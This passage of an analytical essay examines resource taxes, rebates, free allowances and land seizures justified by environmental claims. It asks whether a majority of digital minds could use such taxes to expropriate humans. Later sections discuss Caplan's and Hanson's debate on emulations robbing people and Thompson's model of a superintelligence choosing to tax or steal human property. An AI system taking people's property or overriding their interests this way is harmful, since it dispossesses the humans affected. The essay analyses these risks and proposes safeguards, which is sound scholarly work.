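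Farmers pay the livestock tax on their cows' emissions. The cows have no say in it, and their owners negotiated to protect a business. If the tax became too high, a farmer could keep fewer cows or none, which would count as a success for the tax. A person taxed on their own body would be both the source of the emissions and the one paying for them. At the Danish rate, a tax on human digestion would raise almost nothing. Someone who breathes out methane equivalent to a kilogram of CO2 each year would owe about a third of a krone.

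### Rebates that did not last

In 2019, Canada's federal government began charging for carbon in household fuels in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. It returned about 90 percent of the money to households in regular payments. By 2024 the charge was C$80 a tonne, and a single adult in Ontario received C$560 a year. Those whose purchases carried less than seven tonnes of taxed emissions received more in payments than they paid in carbon charges.

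In October 2023 Canada's government suspended its carbon charge on heating oil for three years. Heating oil is common in the Atlantic provinces, where the governing party held many seats. Most households on the prairies heat with natural gas and kept paying the charge, and Saskatchewan's government responded by refusing to collect it on gas. In March 2025 a new prime minister, Mark Carney, cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, and the last rebate went out later that month. Large industrial emitters still pay a carbon price.

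Abolishing the carbon tax and its rebate together left low emitters worse off, although the rebate was meant to protect them. Many voters noticed fuel prices more than the deposits in their bank accounts.

Austria kept its carbon tax but stopped making the payments that went with it. It introduced a carbon price on transport and heating fuels in October 2022, along with a "climate bonus" for every resident. In 2024 the price was €45 a tonne, and adults received between €145 and €290 depending on how well public transport served their area. A new coalition facing a budget gap abolished the bonus in 2025, while the price rose to €55. Someone whose fuel emitted three tonnes of CO2 a year paid €135 in 2024 and received at least €145, but in 2025 they paid €165 and received nothing.

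Austria kept some compensation in another form by tripling a tax credit for commuters from 2026. This helps people with jobs and long journeys, but not a pensioner with an old boiler. A finance minister short of money had reason to end the payment and keep the tax, even without hostility towards the people who lost out, because the payment was a visible item of public spending and the tax raised revenue.

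### A free allowance in South Africa

A government can also leave a basic amount untaxed or provide it free. South Africa began giving households 6,000 litres of free water a month in 2001, after a cholera outbreak among people who had turned to rivers when they could not pay for piped water. It added 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month in 2003.

The water allowance is based on a household of eight and provides each person with 25 litres a day, half of the modest standard for washing, cooking and sanitation. People in larger households get less. The electricity allowance averages 68 watts for the whole household, while one person living simply needs several hundred watts once food is counted. It is enough for lights and a television, but not for much cooking or heating.

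Soweto residents challenged the allowance in court. Johannesburg had installed prepaid meters that cut off the water when the free allowance ran out, until someone bought more credit. The High Court ruled in 2008 that the city owed each person 50 litres a day, and an appeal court lowered this to 42. In 2009 the Constitutional Court overturned both rulings. It held that the constitution requires reasonable policies and progress over time, and that courts should not fix a number of litres. It found the city's 25 litres reasonable.

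The free electricity allowance has a different weakness. The national treasury funds it for roughly ten million poor households, but only a minority receive it. Many municipalities make people register as poor and prove it repeatedly, and some spend the money on other services. The programme has given millions of people water they would otherwise have had to buy, but its record also shows that a right to a basic amount protects people only as far as the amount meets their bodies' needs and reaches them.

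### If most of the voters were digital

The mechanism behind the hunger estimates would still apply, because it depends on land. But the estimates assume that human incomes rise for decades, which is the main reason hunger falls in the baseline. If digital minds did most of the work and wages collapsed, people living on wages would face the same rise in food prices with much less money. People with good incomes from land or shares might hardly notice the higher prices.

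In Poland and Türkiye, the poorest households spend 3 to 10 times as large a share of their income on energy as the richest do. In the earlier example, a person uses a hundred times as much energy as a digital mind with the same income, a much larger gap than any in the studies.

Sharing energy tax revenue equally helps poor people because they use less energy than average. In a society with a hundred digital minds for every person, equal payments would instead move money from people to digital minds, because the digital minds would use less energy. Suppose each person pays $876 in energy tax, each digital mind pays $8.76, and the government shares the whole sum equally. Everyone receives $17.35, so each digital mind gains $8.59 and each person loses $859. Economists recommend equal dividends to make such taxes fair and popular, but here they would give the digital minds, who are the majority,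 a reason to raise the rate.

The withdrawn rebates are a weaker guide to how a digital majority would treat humans. Many of the Canadian and Austrian voters who gave up the payments had gained from them, so this was not one group exploiting another. A digital majority that paid a rebate only to humans could end it without losing any money itself, and a budget gap like Austria's would be enough of an excuse.

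Denmark's farmers are the most encouraging precedent for a minority facing such a tax. They had a strong organisation and owned land that the government needed. People could have both in a digital economy, at least at first. But each time they sold land to pay the tax, they would have less to bargain with, and New Zealand's farmers won partly because of an election in which the voters were human and many had friends or relatives on farms.

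## Could an environmental argument make taking people's property look legitimate?

Denmark's farmers won a discount on their livestock tax because they were organised and the state wanted their land. Landholders who were not organised have often fared worse. Governments and companies have taken their land while arguing, sometimes sincerely, that others would use it better.

### Locke and the wasted acre

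In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people come to own land by working it. He called land without "improvement of pasturage, tillage, or planting" waste, even if people hunted and gathered food on it. Locke estimated that an enclosed and farmed acre produced ten times as much as an equally fertile acre left in common, then said a hundred times was nearer the truth. He reasoned that someone who lived better on ten farmed acres than they could have on a hundred wild ones had given ninety acres to mankind.

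Locke said that people who enclosed land had to leave enough, and as good, for others. He also said that nobody could enclose an English common without the consent of the other commoners, because English law already recognised their rights. In his account, hunters in America owned the deer they killed but had no comparable claim to the woods. Locke had been secretary to the proprietors of the Carolina colony, and historians disagree about whether he wrote the chapter to justify colonisation.

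Others used the argument to justify taking land. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that peoples who lived by hunting occupied more land than they needed, and could not complain if more industrious nations took some of it. Jefferson's policy towards Native American nations rested on the same comparison of land use.

The Cherokee lost their land even though they used it in the way that was supposed to justify owning it. By the late 1820s they had farms, mills, a written constitution and a newspaper. Georgia gave their land away in a lottery, and in 1838 the US Army drove out about 16,000 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. Low yields therefore cannot have been the real reason for taking the land.

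The Dawes Act of 1887 used a formula based on need to divide reservations into family plots, typically 160 acres, and let the government sell much of the remaining land to settlers as "surplus". Native Americans held about 138 million acres that year and about 48 million in 1934. Once a family received full title to its plot, the land became taxable, and many families lost their land because they could not pay the tax. A fixed allowance for each person's needs can protect people from a resource tax, as in the earlier examples, but here officials used one to decide how much land they could take.

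### Land taken to store carbon

In 2012 James Fairhead, Melissa Leach and Ian Scoones popularised the term "green grabbing" in an article of that name, which defined it as "the appropriation of land and resources for environmental ends". These include nature reserves, biofuels and forests planted to absorb carbon. They argued that environmental damage in one place creates a market for repairs in another. A company that wants to offset its emissions will pay for trees, so land that was worth little to investors becomes valuable for the carbon it can hold, and the people living there become an obstacle to using it.

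In 2005, for example, the Ugandan government licensed the New Forests Company, a British firm, to grow pine and eucalyptus on roughly 20,000 hectares for 50 years. Oxfam reported in 2011 that more than 22,000 people in two districts had lost their homes and land to make way for the trees. The New York Times reported that the company hoped to earn up to $1.8 million a year from carbon credits, or about $80 a year for each person evicted.

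Officials said the residents were trespassing in forest reserves. Many residents answered that their families had lived there for decades, some on land given to veterans of the Second World War. The company said that people had left voluntarily and that any evictions were the government's responsibility. After the residents complained to the ombudsman of the World Bank's private lending arm, mediators brokered agreements in 2013 and 2014. The company paid for community projects under these agreements, and the trees remained on the land.

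The climate benefit was real but small. If the plantations absorb 6 tonnes of CO2 per hectare a year, the figure Walters used for mature forest, 20,000 hectares offset 120,000 tonnes a year, the footprint of about 7,000 Americans. Distant credit buyers could keep emitting because Ugandan farmers, whose own emissions were tiny, gave up their fields.

### Why outsiders accepted it

Locke's followers and the carbon investors could each point to a measure that seemed impartial, such as bushels per acre or tonnes of CO2. But whoever picks the measure also decides what to leave out. Locke compared harvests and ignored what the woods meant to the people who lived in them. A carbon credit counts the carbon in a eucalyptus tree but not the loss of the cassava that grew there before.

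Those taking property could also claim a public purpose. Locke said that farmers who enclosed land added to the common stock of mankind, and the plantations helped slow climate change. A partly true claim persuades people better than a false one, because its critics seem to be arguing against growing food or protecting the climate.

The people who lost the land had little say. Native American nations had no seats in Congress, and most Ugandan farmers had no title deeds. Denmark's livestock tax also combines a neutral measure with a public purpose, but Danish farmers got good terms, probably in large part because they took part in the negotiations.

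A government dominated by digital minds could easily find a measure and a purpose to justify taking people's property. It might choose thinking per kilowatt-hour or homes per hectare, and say it was protecting the climate or wildlife. It is much less certain that people would have enough political influence to resist.

### Twenty years of food

On 20 February 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made a comparison of this kind in New Delhi. His interviewer had raised a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a phone several times. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) quotes his reply that training a human also takes a lot of energy: about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time.

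Altman was defending AI's electricity use and did not suggest charging people for theirs. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called concern about AI's total energy use fair and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He thought it was right to compare the energy a person uses to answer a question with the energy a trained model uses to answer it, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure.

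On that narrow measure he may be right. Altman has put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A body running on 100 watts uses that much in 12 seconds, and a brain on 20 watts uses it in about a minute, so a person who needs several minutes to answer uses more. (The comparison sets electricity against food, and it leaves out the energy of the person who asked.)

Altman also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived as part of the energy needed to produce one person today. But AI models learn from what those people wrote, and their descendants built the machines, so the comparison should count that energy for AI too.

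Sridhar Vembu, the chief scientist of the software company Zoho, objected on X that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. His objection gets closer to the difficulty than any correction to the arithmetic. People eat to live, whether or not anyone has a question for them to answer. If a person and a chatbot are treated as two devices for producing answers, food becomes an input, and a sensible manager buys less of an expensive input. The page-writing study by Tomlinson and colleagues is easily read the same way.

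A comparison becomes an argument for taking resources only if someone adds that energy should go to whoever does the most thinking with it, and that people who do less have a weaker right to what they own. Locke took a similar step when he went from comparing harvests to saying who could own the land. Neither Altman nor Tomlinson and colleagues took that step.

### For now, data centres get the bill

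Most new laws and proposals place charges on machines rather than on biological bodies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* surveys proposals to tax computing hardware, robots, tokens, energy and land, mostly to fund an income for people. It also discusses a plan in which countries cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and share the proceeds among citizens.

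These taxes differ in whether people would have to pay them directly:

| What the government charges for | Who pays | Does a household pay directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Companies that sell AI output, or their customers | Only if it buys AI services |
| Permits for robots and chips | Companies that build them | No |
| Electricity in data centres | Data centre operators | No |
| All electricity | Everyone with a meter | Yes |
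| Land | Every landowner | Yes, if it owns land |

The survey predicts that token taxes will eventually raise little revenue. Once AI can do all the work, software is plentiful and hardware is scarce, so income goes to the owners of hardware. Taxes on land and energy should keep raising revenue, because hardware needs both. The survey also notes that energy is easier to tax than robots, since meters already exist. But a government that taxed land and energy for revenue would also be taxing things that biological bodies need.

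Electricity meters also don't record what the electricity is used for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* says that utilities already measure data centres' electricity and water, but separating AI's share from the rest is much harder. For instance, if the text behind a search engine's results is later used to train a model, it is unclear whether the search used electricity for AI. An official who wanted to avoid disputes over what counts as AI use could tax every kilowatt-hour.

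Virginia has a large data centre industry, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until July 2028. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) puts the cost to the industry at about $600 million a year, with a cap. The legislature kept the industry's sales tax exemptions, which are worth nearly $2 billion a year, so the companies still save more through the exemptions than they pay in the new tax. The governor said the deal would make the industry pay "its fair share", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

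Virginia already taxed everyone's electricity, with lower rates for large users. *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, from the opinion blog Bacon's Rebellion, explains that the rate was highest, at about 0.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, on a customer's first 2,500 kilowatt-hours a month, and fell to about 0.09 cents above 50,000. The retired woman in the earlier examples would pay the top rate on everything she used, though this would cost her only $19 a year. Legislators could have written that law without any hostility to pensioners. With the new tax, data centres pay about seven times her rate.

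If the new rate applied to her as well, she would owe $132 a year. Virginia households already face an environmental charge of about that size. Aton reports that the state was about to rejoin a regional carbon market, and that its largest utility planned to add about $13 a month to bills to cover the cost. Nearly half of the state's revenue from the market would go to rebates for electricity customers.

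The data centre money has no such link to households. Beyer (2026), in *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill to pass proceeds of the state’s*, reported on 1 December that a Republican legislator wanted to give the money to residential electricity customers. Leaders of the Democratic majority in the state senate thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and the revenue has gone to healthcare.

The federal government may go further. *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden proposed a low single-digit excise tax on data centres and an end to their tax breaks in August, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium on building them. The House has passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centres to cover the cost of their electricity (News From The States,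 *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

The most detailed proposal is a bipartisan Senate bill from the autumn. *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) explains that new data centres of 20 megawatts or more would have to pay for all the extra generation, storage and power lines they require. Regulators could charge large data centres more than that and use the surplus to cut other customers' bills. An unnamed industry official called parts of the bill discriminatory on an unprecedented scale, and Travis Fisher of the libertarian Cato Institute gave it mild support despite worrying about the precedent.

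Taxing data centres' electricity more heavily than households' protects humans, so it matters whether that difference counts as discrimination. While a data centre is legally just a building full of equipment, charging it more than a household is an ordinary policy choice. If the same building were legally recognised as home to a million persons, a special tax on its electricity would be hard to defend. The obvious remedy would be a single rate for everybody, which the next government could then raise.

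*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that the US Congress can approve major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. A digital majority could therefore change the tax code even if it were too small to change property law.

### How much a digital majority would gain

People use little of the energy that reaches Earth. At 2 kilowatts each, 8.2 billion people use about 16 terawatts, which is roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet (about 174,000 terawatts). Shulman and Bostrom's compromise happens to reserve the same share of resources for humans.

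Each digital mind would gain less from taking people's energy as the digital majority grew. Suppose there are a hundred digital minds for each person, and each mind runs on 20 watts. If the minds took all the energy people use, each would have twice as much energy as before. With ten thousand digital minds per person, each would gain 1 percent.

Farms cover 4.8 billion hectares, about 45 percent of the land that is not ice, desert or bare rock. Solar panels on all this farmland, at 10 watts per square metre, would supply 480 terawatts, about 30 times the power people use. So for a digital mind, the average person's share of farmland is worth far more than their share of the power grid.

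Digital minds would probably not need the farms at first. Deserts and other bare ground cover about 2,800 million hectares, enough for 280 terawatts, or 14 trillion minds at 20 watts each. But a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a person, like Hanson's typical emulation, would use 20 kilowatts on the same hardware, and 14 billion of them would fill the same land. Fast minds would also want to live close together. To them, a round-trip signal to a desert 3,000 kilometres away would seem to take at least 20 seconds, so they might compete for land near cities long before the deserts were full.

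Even then, digital minds could buy the land. In the earlier example, a hectare of wheat brought in $875 a year and a hectare of solar panels about $44,000, so they could pay farmers many times what the crop earned. People could safely sell much of their farmland, since a plain diet for everyone would take only about a sixth of what is farmed today. A confiscatory tax would therefore only save digital minds the purchase price.

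In an assessment of Hanson's scenario on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that people would hold most of the wealth, although emulations would vastly outnumber them and people would contribute nothing to production. The emulations might barely want people's electricity but badly want their land, shares and patents. They could use an environmental tax to take that wealth even if the tax had a trivial effect on the environment.

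### Shared institutions and fast generations

Hanson hopes that shared legal, financial and political systems, along with many personal ties, would make emulations reluctant to rob people. Robbery would damage institutions that the emulations also needed.

Caplan's reply, also on Econlib, is about time. Emulations would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each of their generations had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating people, the chance over a human year would be about 40 percent. The calculation is

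risk per year = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

where n is the number of generations in a year. A result of 40 percent requires about 100 generations. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human pace, a year contains 33 generations of 30 years, and the risk is about 15 percent. Over ten years, that still adds up to 81 percent.

The formula depends on the risk staying the same in every generation. If each generation that respected people's property made doing so more normal, and the risk halved each time as a result, the total would never exceed about 1 percent. Caplan expects the opposite, because he thinks emulations would have a separate identity and separate social networks within a few generations, which is how ugly conflicts between groups begin. He sees no such danger from AIs that are psychologically robot-like, and expects people to stay in charge of those.

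Hanson answered that "a reasonable hope" was not a promise. He said he had been describing a period that might last only a year or two, and could say little about what came after. Caplan replied that this did not refute his argument, since it implied that people would probably be wiped out about a year into that period.

Caplan's argument is hard to reconcile with the worry about energy taxes. To live through a hundred generations in a calendar year, emulations would have to run about 3,000 times as fast as a person. If running at human pace takes 20 watts, each would use 60 kilowatts and pay about 44 times as much energy tax as the retired woman. So they would be more likely to vote for a tax on farmland, or for an energy tax that exempted electricity used for work.

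### When taxing pays better than stealing

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models what a superintelligence would do if it gave no weight to human welfare and wanted zinc, which people own and mine. Its behavior depends on how well people can punish it, escape from it or withhold their work.

- If people can punish theft, and would lose more by letting it happen than by punishing it, the superintelligence trades.
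- If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move part of their production to a rival's territory. A patient superintelligence therefore skims a little, so that they stay.
- If people have nowhere to go, a patient one taxes them and an impatient one steals everything.
- If it has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance.

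In the third case, the superintelligence prefers tax to theft when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

S is what a superintelligence gets by stealing everything now, s is what it can take in each later year from people who no longer bother to produce much, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a unit of zinc next year is worth to it today. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, taxing is better than stealing when δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such a threshold easily, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies ahead.

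This reassurance is weaker for a mind that runs much faster than a human's. A mind that cares 0.1 percent less about each further year of its own experience is extremely patient. But at a thousand times human speed, it experiences a thousand years in each calendar year, so δ falls to 0.37. People's mines and harvests run on calendar time, so next year's tax could seem very far away to a fast mind.

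The model also protects people only if they produce something. Thompson argues that people would still have useful work, because a superintelligence's time would be better spent on things only it could do. Korinek's and Barnett's arguments about wages suggest that this work might not pay enough to keep a person alive. A retired landowner is in an even worse position, because she has no future output to withhold and cannot move her land to a rival's territory. If her land would bring in 45 a year after she is gone and the tax on her would bring in 40, the formula requires a δ of 1.09, which is impossible, so taking the land is always more profitable.

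A ruler that nobody could stop would need no environmental argument. Hanson expects restraint while digital minds still depend on courts, investors and one another's trust. The argument is useful to them under those conditions because a uniform charge alarms other owners less than open seizure does.

Gradual increases would also help make the taking look legitimate, because no single generation of voters would do anything that looked like taking a farm. In Thompson's first case, people tolerate a harm that costs less than fighting it. Suppose a government charges $10 a year for each hectare of farmland to pay for lost wildlife habitat. Farming does destroy habitat, so the charge starts out defensible. Each generation of voters then raises it by 5 percent, and there are about 33 generations in a calendar year. The first increase is 50 cents a hectare, which no farmer would go to court over.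 The charge is $51 after one year, $259 after two, and $1,315 after three, which is more than the hectare's wheat is worth.

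## When does a resource tax become expropriation, and what would prevent it?

A habitat charge on farmland that starts at $10 a hectare and rises by 5 percent with each generation of fast-living voters passes $1,300 within three years. The first bill is not expropriation, but a $1,300 bill leaves the farmer with nothing. A usable test should show roughly where between the two the government stops charging for damage and starts taking the farm.

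### Four questions

1. Does the rate exceed the external cost?
2. Does the tax cut into what a body needs?
3. Can people avoid it and still keep their bodies?
4. Does the government return the revenue, and to whom?

A tax no higher than the harm a person causes is not expropriation, because it charges them for something they took from others. A higher tax needs another justification, since the excess raises revenue rather than correcting harm, but that alone does not make it expropriation. Income taxes correct no harm, and few people think every income tax is expropriation.

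The second question has a numerical answer. The highest energy tax a person can pay without going short is

highest rate = (y − c) / m

where y is their income, c is the cost of a plain life before the tax, and m is the energy that such a life takes. With the earlier figures of $5,000 for c and 6,130 kilowatt-hours for m, someone with $20,000 a year could pay up to $2.45 per kilowatt-hour. Someone with $5,500 could pay about 8 cents, and someone with $5,000 could pay nothing.

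Above that rate, people have to sell what they own to pay the tax, even though their property isn't taxed. Suppose a retired man has $125,000 in shares, which earn him exactly the $5,000 a year he needs. With a tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, his shares run out after about 73 years, which is probably longer than he will live. At 20 cents they run out after 41 years, and at a dollar after 15.

The third question is whether a tax changes behaviour or is a charge for having a body. A person who uses 2,000 watts owes $876 a year under the 5-cent tax. They could cut this to $307 by living on 700 watts, if they could afford the equipment. They could avoid the remaining $307 only by uploading or dying.

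The fourth question matters because a tax takes little from people who get the money back. All four answers fit into one calculation. Let R be the yearly income from a property, E the yearly harm that its use does to others, T the yearly tax, and D the amount the owner gets back. Then

share taken = (T − E − D) / (R − E)

The bottom line is what the property earns after its owner pays for the harm. T should be the bill left after any savings the owner could reasonably make.

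Suppose the hectare of farmland rents for $300 a year and the original $10 charge matched the harm, leaving $290 of annual value. After one year of increases the charge is $51, and the $41 above the harm takes 14 percent of that value. After two years the charge is $259, and the excess takes 86 percent. If the government paid the farmer back $200 a year, the 86 percent would fall to 17 percent.

A tax amounts to expropriation if it takes nearly all of a property's value, or if people have to sell their property to keep their bodies alive. Any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, but taking a tenth of the value is an ordinary tax and taking nine-tenths is not. Owners can also lose everything without being expropriated. For example, a factory whose pollution costs others more than the factory earns may close when it has to pay for the damage, but this takes nothing its owner had a right to keep.

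| Tax, if the treasury keeps the revenue | Above the harm? | Can the payer live on what is left? | Avoidable in a body? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a tonne on carbon, equal to the harm; income $20,000 | No | Yes | About five-sixths, with clean power | Payment for damage |
| 5 cents per kWh on clean power; income $20,000 | Yes | Yes | About two-thirds | Revenue tax |
| $1 per kWh on clean power; income $5,000 from shares | Yes | No | None of it | Expropriation over 15 years |
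| $11,000 a year on a garden that would rent for $12,000; income $12,000 | Yes | No | Only by selling at a twelfth of the old price | Expropriation at once |

*Illustrative figures. They ignore the tiny harm done by waste heat.*

The test leaves out motives because an official who wants to protect skylarks can take a farm as completely as one who wants the land for servers.

### Who loses when a land charge begins

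The garden in the last row loses its value on the day the government announces the charge. A buyer who can earn interest at rate r elsewhere will pay a price P for land only if the land's yearly income is at least r × P. Before the charge, that income is the rent, R, so the price is R/r. A permanent charge of T a year reduces the income to R − T, and the price becomes

P = (R − T) / r

The price falls by T/r, the present value of all future payments. In the opening example, a tax of $11,000 a year at 4 percent interest lowers the price from $300,000 to $25,000. The woman who owns the garden when the price falls loses $275,000. The next owner pays the tax but loses nothing, because the land was $275,000 cheaper.

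If a later government repeals the charge after the woman has sold, the price goes back up to $300,000 and the buyer gets the windfall. To compensate her fully, the government would have to pay her $275,000 when it announced the charge. Borrowing that sum at 4 percent costs $11,000 a year, exactly what the charge brings in. A land charge therefore raises no net revenue if the government fully compensates its first payers.

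Expected increases in the charge also lower the price. A constant charge of $1,000 a year would take $25,000 off the price. If buyers expect it to grow by 2 percent a year, the loss is T/(r − g), where g is the growth rate, or about $50,000. Owners can therefore lose a lot from a small charge if buyers don't trust the people who set it to keep it low.

A tax set as a percentage of the land's value is less dangerous. *Tax Capitalization*, a page by supporters of land taxes, gives the price under such a tax as R/(r + t), where t is the tax rate. A 4 percent tax would halve the price of the woman's garden to $150,000. Because the bill shrinks along with the price, no percentage can bring the price to zero. A fixed charge per square metre can bring it to zero, and once the charge exceeds the rent, the owner would be better off giving the land away.

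Two studies of a Danish reform disagree about how well the price formula works. In 2007 Denmark merged 270 municipalities into 98, and each new one had to set a single land tax rate. The rate rose in 139 areas and fell in 105. Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, found that the average house cost almost the same in both groups in 2003. By 2007 houses where the rate rose were 78,000 kroner cheaper, a gap that began to open when the government announced the reform. They concluded that prices had fallen by the full value of the future taxes.

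Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, compared repeat sales of the same homes in neighbouring municipalities until 2019 and found no effect on prices. Their result rules out a price fall equal to the full value of the future taxes unless buyers discount those taxes by at least 8 percent a year, and most estimates for housing are between 2 and 5 percent. They suggest that this may be because Danish rent rules let landlords add tax increases to the rent, in which case tenants and later buyers would share the burden. Owners in the areas where taxes rose were no more likely to sell, but fewer older people owned homes there afterwards, probably because fewer moved in.

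The later study covers a longer period and makes a closer comparison. But its result may not apply to a very large charge, since both studies cover changes of a few tenths of a percent of land value. If the woman rented, her landlord would have to raise a $12,000 rent to $23,000 to pass on the whole $11,000, and few tenants could pay that. If landlords pass on part of a charge, the test should count the tenants' losses as well as the owner's.

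### Did the owner have a claim to begin with?

The test compares what people have after a tax with what they had before it. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier amount means anything.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they justly acquired from nature or justly received from someone entitled to it. He compared taxing earnings to forced labour. If he is right, the baseline is what people own before tax. The woman's garden is hers, and a government that charges her more than the harm she does needs a strong justification for every dollar of the excess.

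Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The Myth of Ownership*, reject pre-tax income as the baseline for what people own. They argue that banks, companies and money depend on a legal system, which in turn depends on taxes. Nobody could have earned their pre-tax income without taxes, so nobody can claim to own all of it. In their view, people own what a legitimate system leaves them after tax.

Murphy and Nagel want us to judge the whole system of property and taxes together, and they do not say that any tax is acceptable. A digital majority might like their argument, because if property is whatever the law leaves people, a new land charge cannot take anything from anyone. But a majority that relied on them would have to show that a system in which people sell their homes to pay for heating is fair to those people.

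Murphy and Nagel allow that a property system should give some weight to individual freedom. A review in the libertarian *Mises Review* replies that if people must own something to be free, the government may not tax it away. This supports the second question in the test, because a person who cannot afford heat or food has very little freedom.

Wendt (2023), in *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, looks for a position between the two camps. Nozick's theory has a practical problem, because almost nothing owned today has a clean history of just transfers. Human landowners who relied on the theory against a digital majority would have to explain how their ancestors got the land. Wendt instead defends property because it lets economies thrive and lets individuals plan and run their own lives. Property can do this only if owners have stable control over it.

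Tax law helps define property, so Wendt concludes that taxation in itself takes nothing from anyone. But a tax system that leaves owners too little control defeats the purpose of having property and infringes their rights. Suppose you build a statue from rocks you legally own. You should own the statue too, regardless of your legal rights to it, because controlling the rocks includes being free to shape them. A government would wrong you by confiscating the statue or by taxing you more than any justifiable system could demand.

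Wendt adds that confiscation is an extraordinary, one-time act, while taxation follows a standing rule. A new $11,000 charge on a garden has some features of each. It applies to every garden and recurs every year, but the whole loss falls on one owner on one day, much as it would if officials had seized the land. That owner also bought or kept the garden under the old rules, and Wendt gives moral weight to expectations formed that way.

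On this account, the baseline for the test is what owners could reasonably expect to keep under a justifiable system. This is not an exact amount, since many tax systems are justifiable and they would leave owners with different amounts. Wendt also says that property rules may not exclude any group of people. If digital minds count as people, a law that barred them from owning land would be open to the same objection as a tax that drove humans off it.

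*Misled by Property* calls it a conceptual mistake to equate taxation with expropriation, and argues that justifications for property have little bearing on whether a tax is just. Someone who accepts this could stop using the word "expropriation" and still apply the test, because the man who has to sell his shares to stay warm has a complaint whatever the tax is called.

### Taxing only the damage

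One safeguard is a law that caps every resource tax at the external cost. It would rule out most of the taxes in the earlier examples, including the 5-cent tax on wind power.

Somebody has to estimate the harm, and the estimates for a tonne of carbon dioxide in a single survey differed more than twentyfold. A majority that appointed the experts could therefore pick from the top of the range. It could also define harm too broadly. Officials might count the loss of homes that digital minds could have had on a person's land as a harm to those minds, although the price of the land already covers that loss.

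A correct rate can also be high. Waste heat from trillions of digital minds could justify charging each person hundreds of dollars a year, and a worldwide carbon tax can push people into hunger even when set at the rate climate policy requires. The cap therefore protects people from taxes that are environmental in name only, but not from genuine environmental taxes.

### An allowance for the body

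Another safeguard is to leave the first units of a resource untaxed. The main argument for this comes from the American philosopher Henry Shue. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue argued that emissions people need for survival or a decent life should have priority. Shue objected to cutting emissions wherever it was cheapest, because that would treat the emissions from a poor family's cooking like those from a rich family's pleasure trips. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue explained that the distinction was meant to keep schemes like cap-and-trade from pricing people who could afford only fossil fuels out of energy. Now that clean power can be as cheap as fossil fuel, Shue applies the same distinction to energy.

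Göran Duus-Otterström, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, accepts the right to subsistence emissions but denies that this right exempts anyone from paying. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin to survive but should pay for the window afterwards. Similarly, according to *All who can should pay, even for their basic greenhouse gas emissions* (2023), a press release about this research, people should compensate for even their most basic emissions, ideally through their yearly tax bill, unless paying would leave them without necessities.

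Exempting only the poor costs less than giving everyone a free allowance. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, exempting 6,130 kilowatt-hours costs the treasury $307 for each person, including the rich. But a government that exempts only the poor has to identify them, and South Africa's free electricity reaches only a minority of the poor households it is meant for.

The allowance has a worse weakness when most taxpayers are digital. Suppose the law treats everyone alike and exempts the energy each being needs to live, which is 6,130 kilowatt-hours a year for a person and 175 for a digital mind that draws 20 watts. The digital mind pays nothing because it uses only what it needs to live, while a person who uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours pays $570. People keep enough to live on, but they pay the entire tax, and the digital majority can raise the rate without paying anything itself.

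An allowance on the electricity meter also doesn't cover the energy used to produce food, clothes and medicine, which people pay for in shop prices. To cover it, the government would have to pay people the $307 in cash. The size of the allowance is open to dispute because the energy a person needs depends on their boiler and house.

A guaranteed minimum could become a maximum. In *Emissions sufficientarianism*, Duus-Otterström (2024) argues that people have a moral right to emit for their basic needs and that only such emissions are permissible. This is a serious position on greenhouse gases, because they do real damage and the carbon budget is limited. But a majority could misapply the reasoning to clean energy and declare any use above 700 watts per person surplus. American officials did much the same with reservation land, declaring what was left surplus after they had measured out family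 plots.

### Paying the money back

Equal dividends would move money from people to digital minds, as the example with a hundred digital minds per person showed. Each recipient's gain or loss is

net gain = t × (average use − own use)

where t is the tax per kilowatt-hour. Anyone who uses more than the average loses. Take one person who uses 2,000 watts and nine digital minds that use 20 watts each, with a tax of 5 cents. The person pays $876 and the digital minds pay $8.76 each, for a total of about $955. An equal dividend gives everyone $95, so the person loses $781 and each digital mind gains $87. With 1,000 digital minds, the dividend is $9.63 and the person loses $866.

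A dividend paid only to people would reverse this. With nine digital minds, the person would get back the whole $955 and come out $79 ahead. With 1,000, the person would receive $9,636, almost twice the cost of a plain life, and most of it would come from digital minds that received no dividend.

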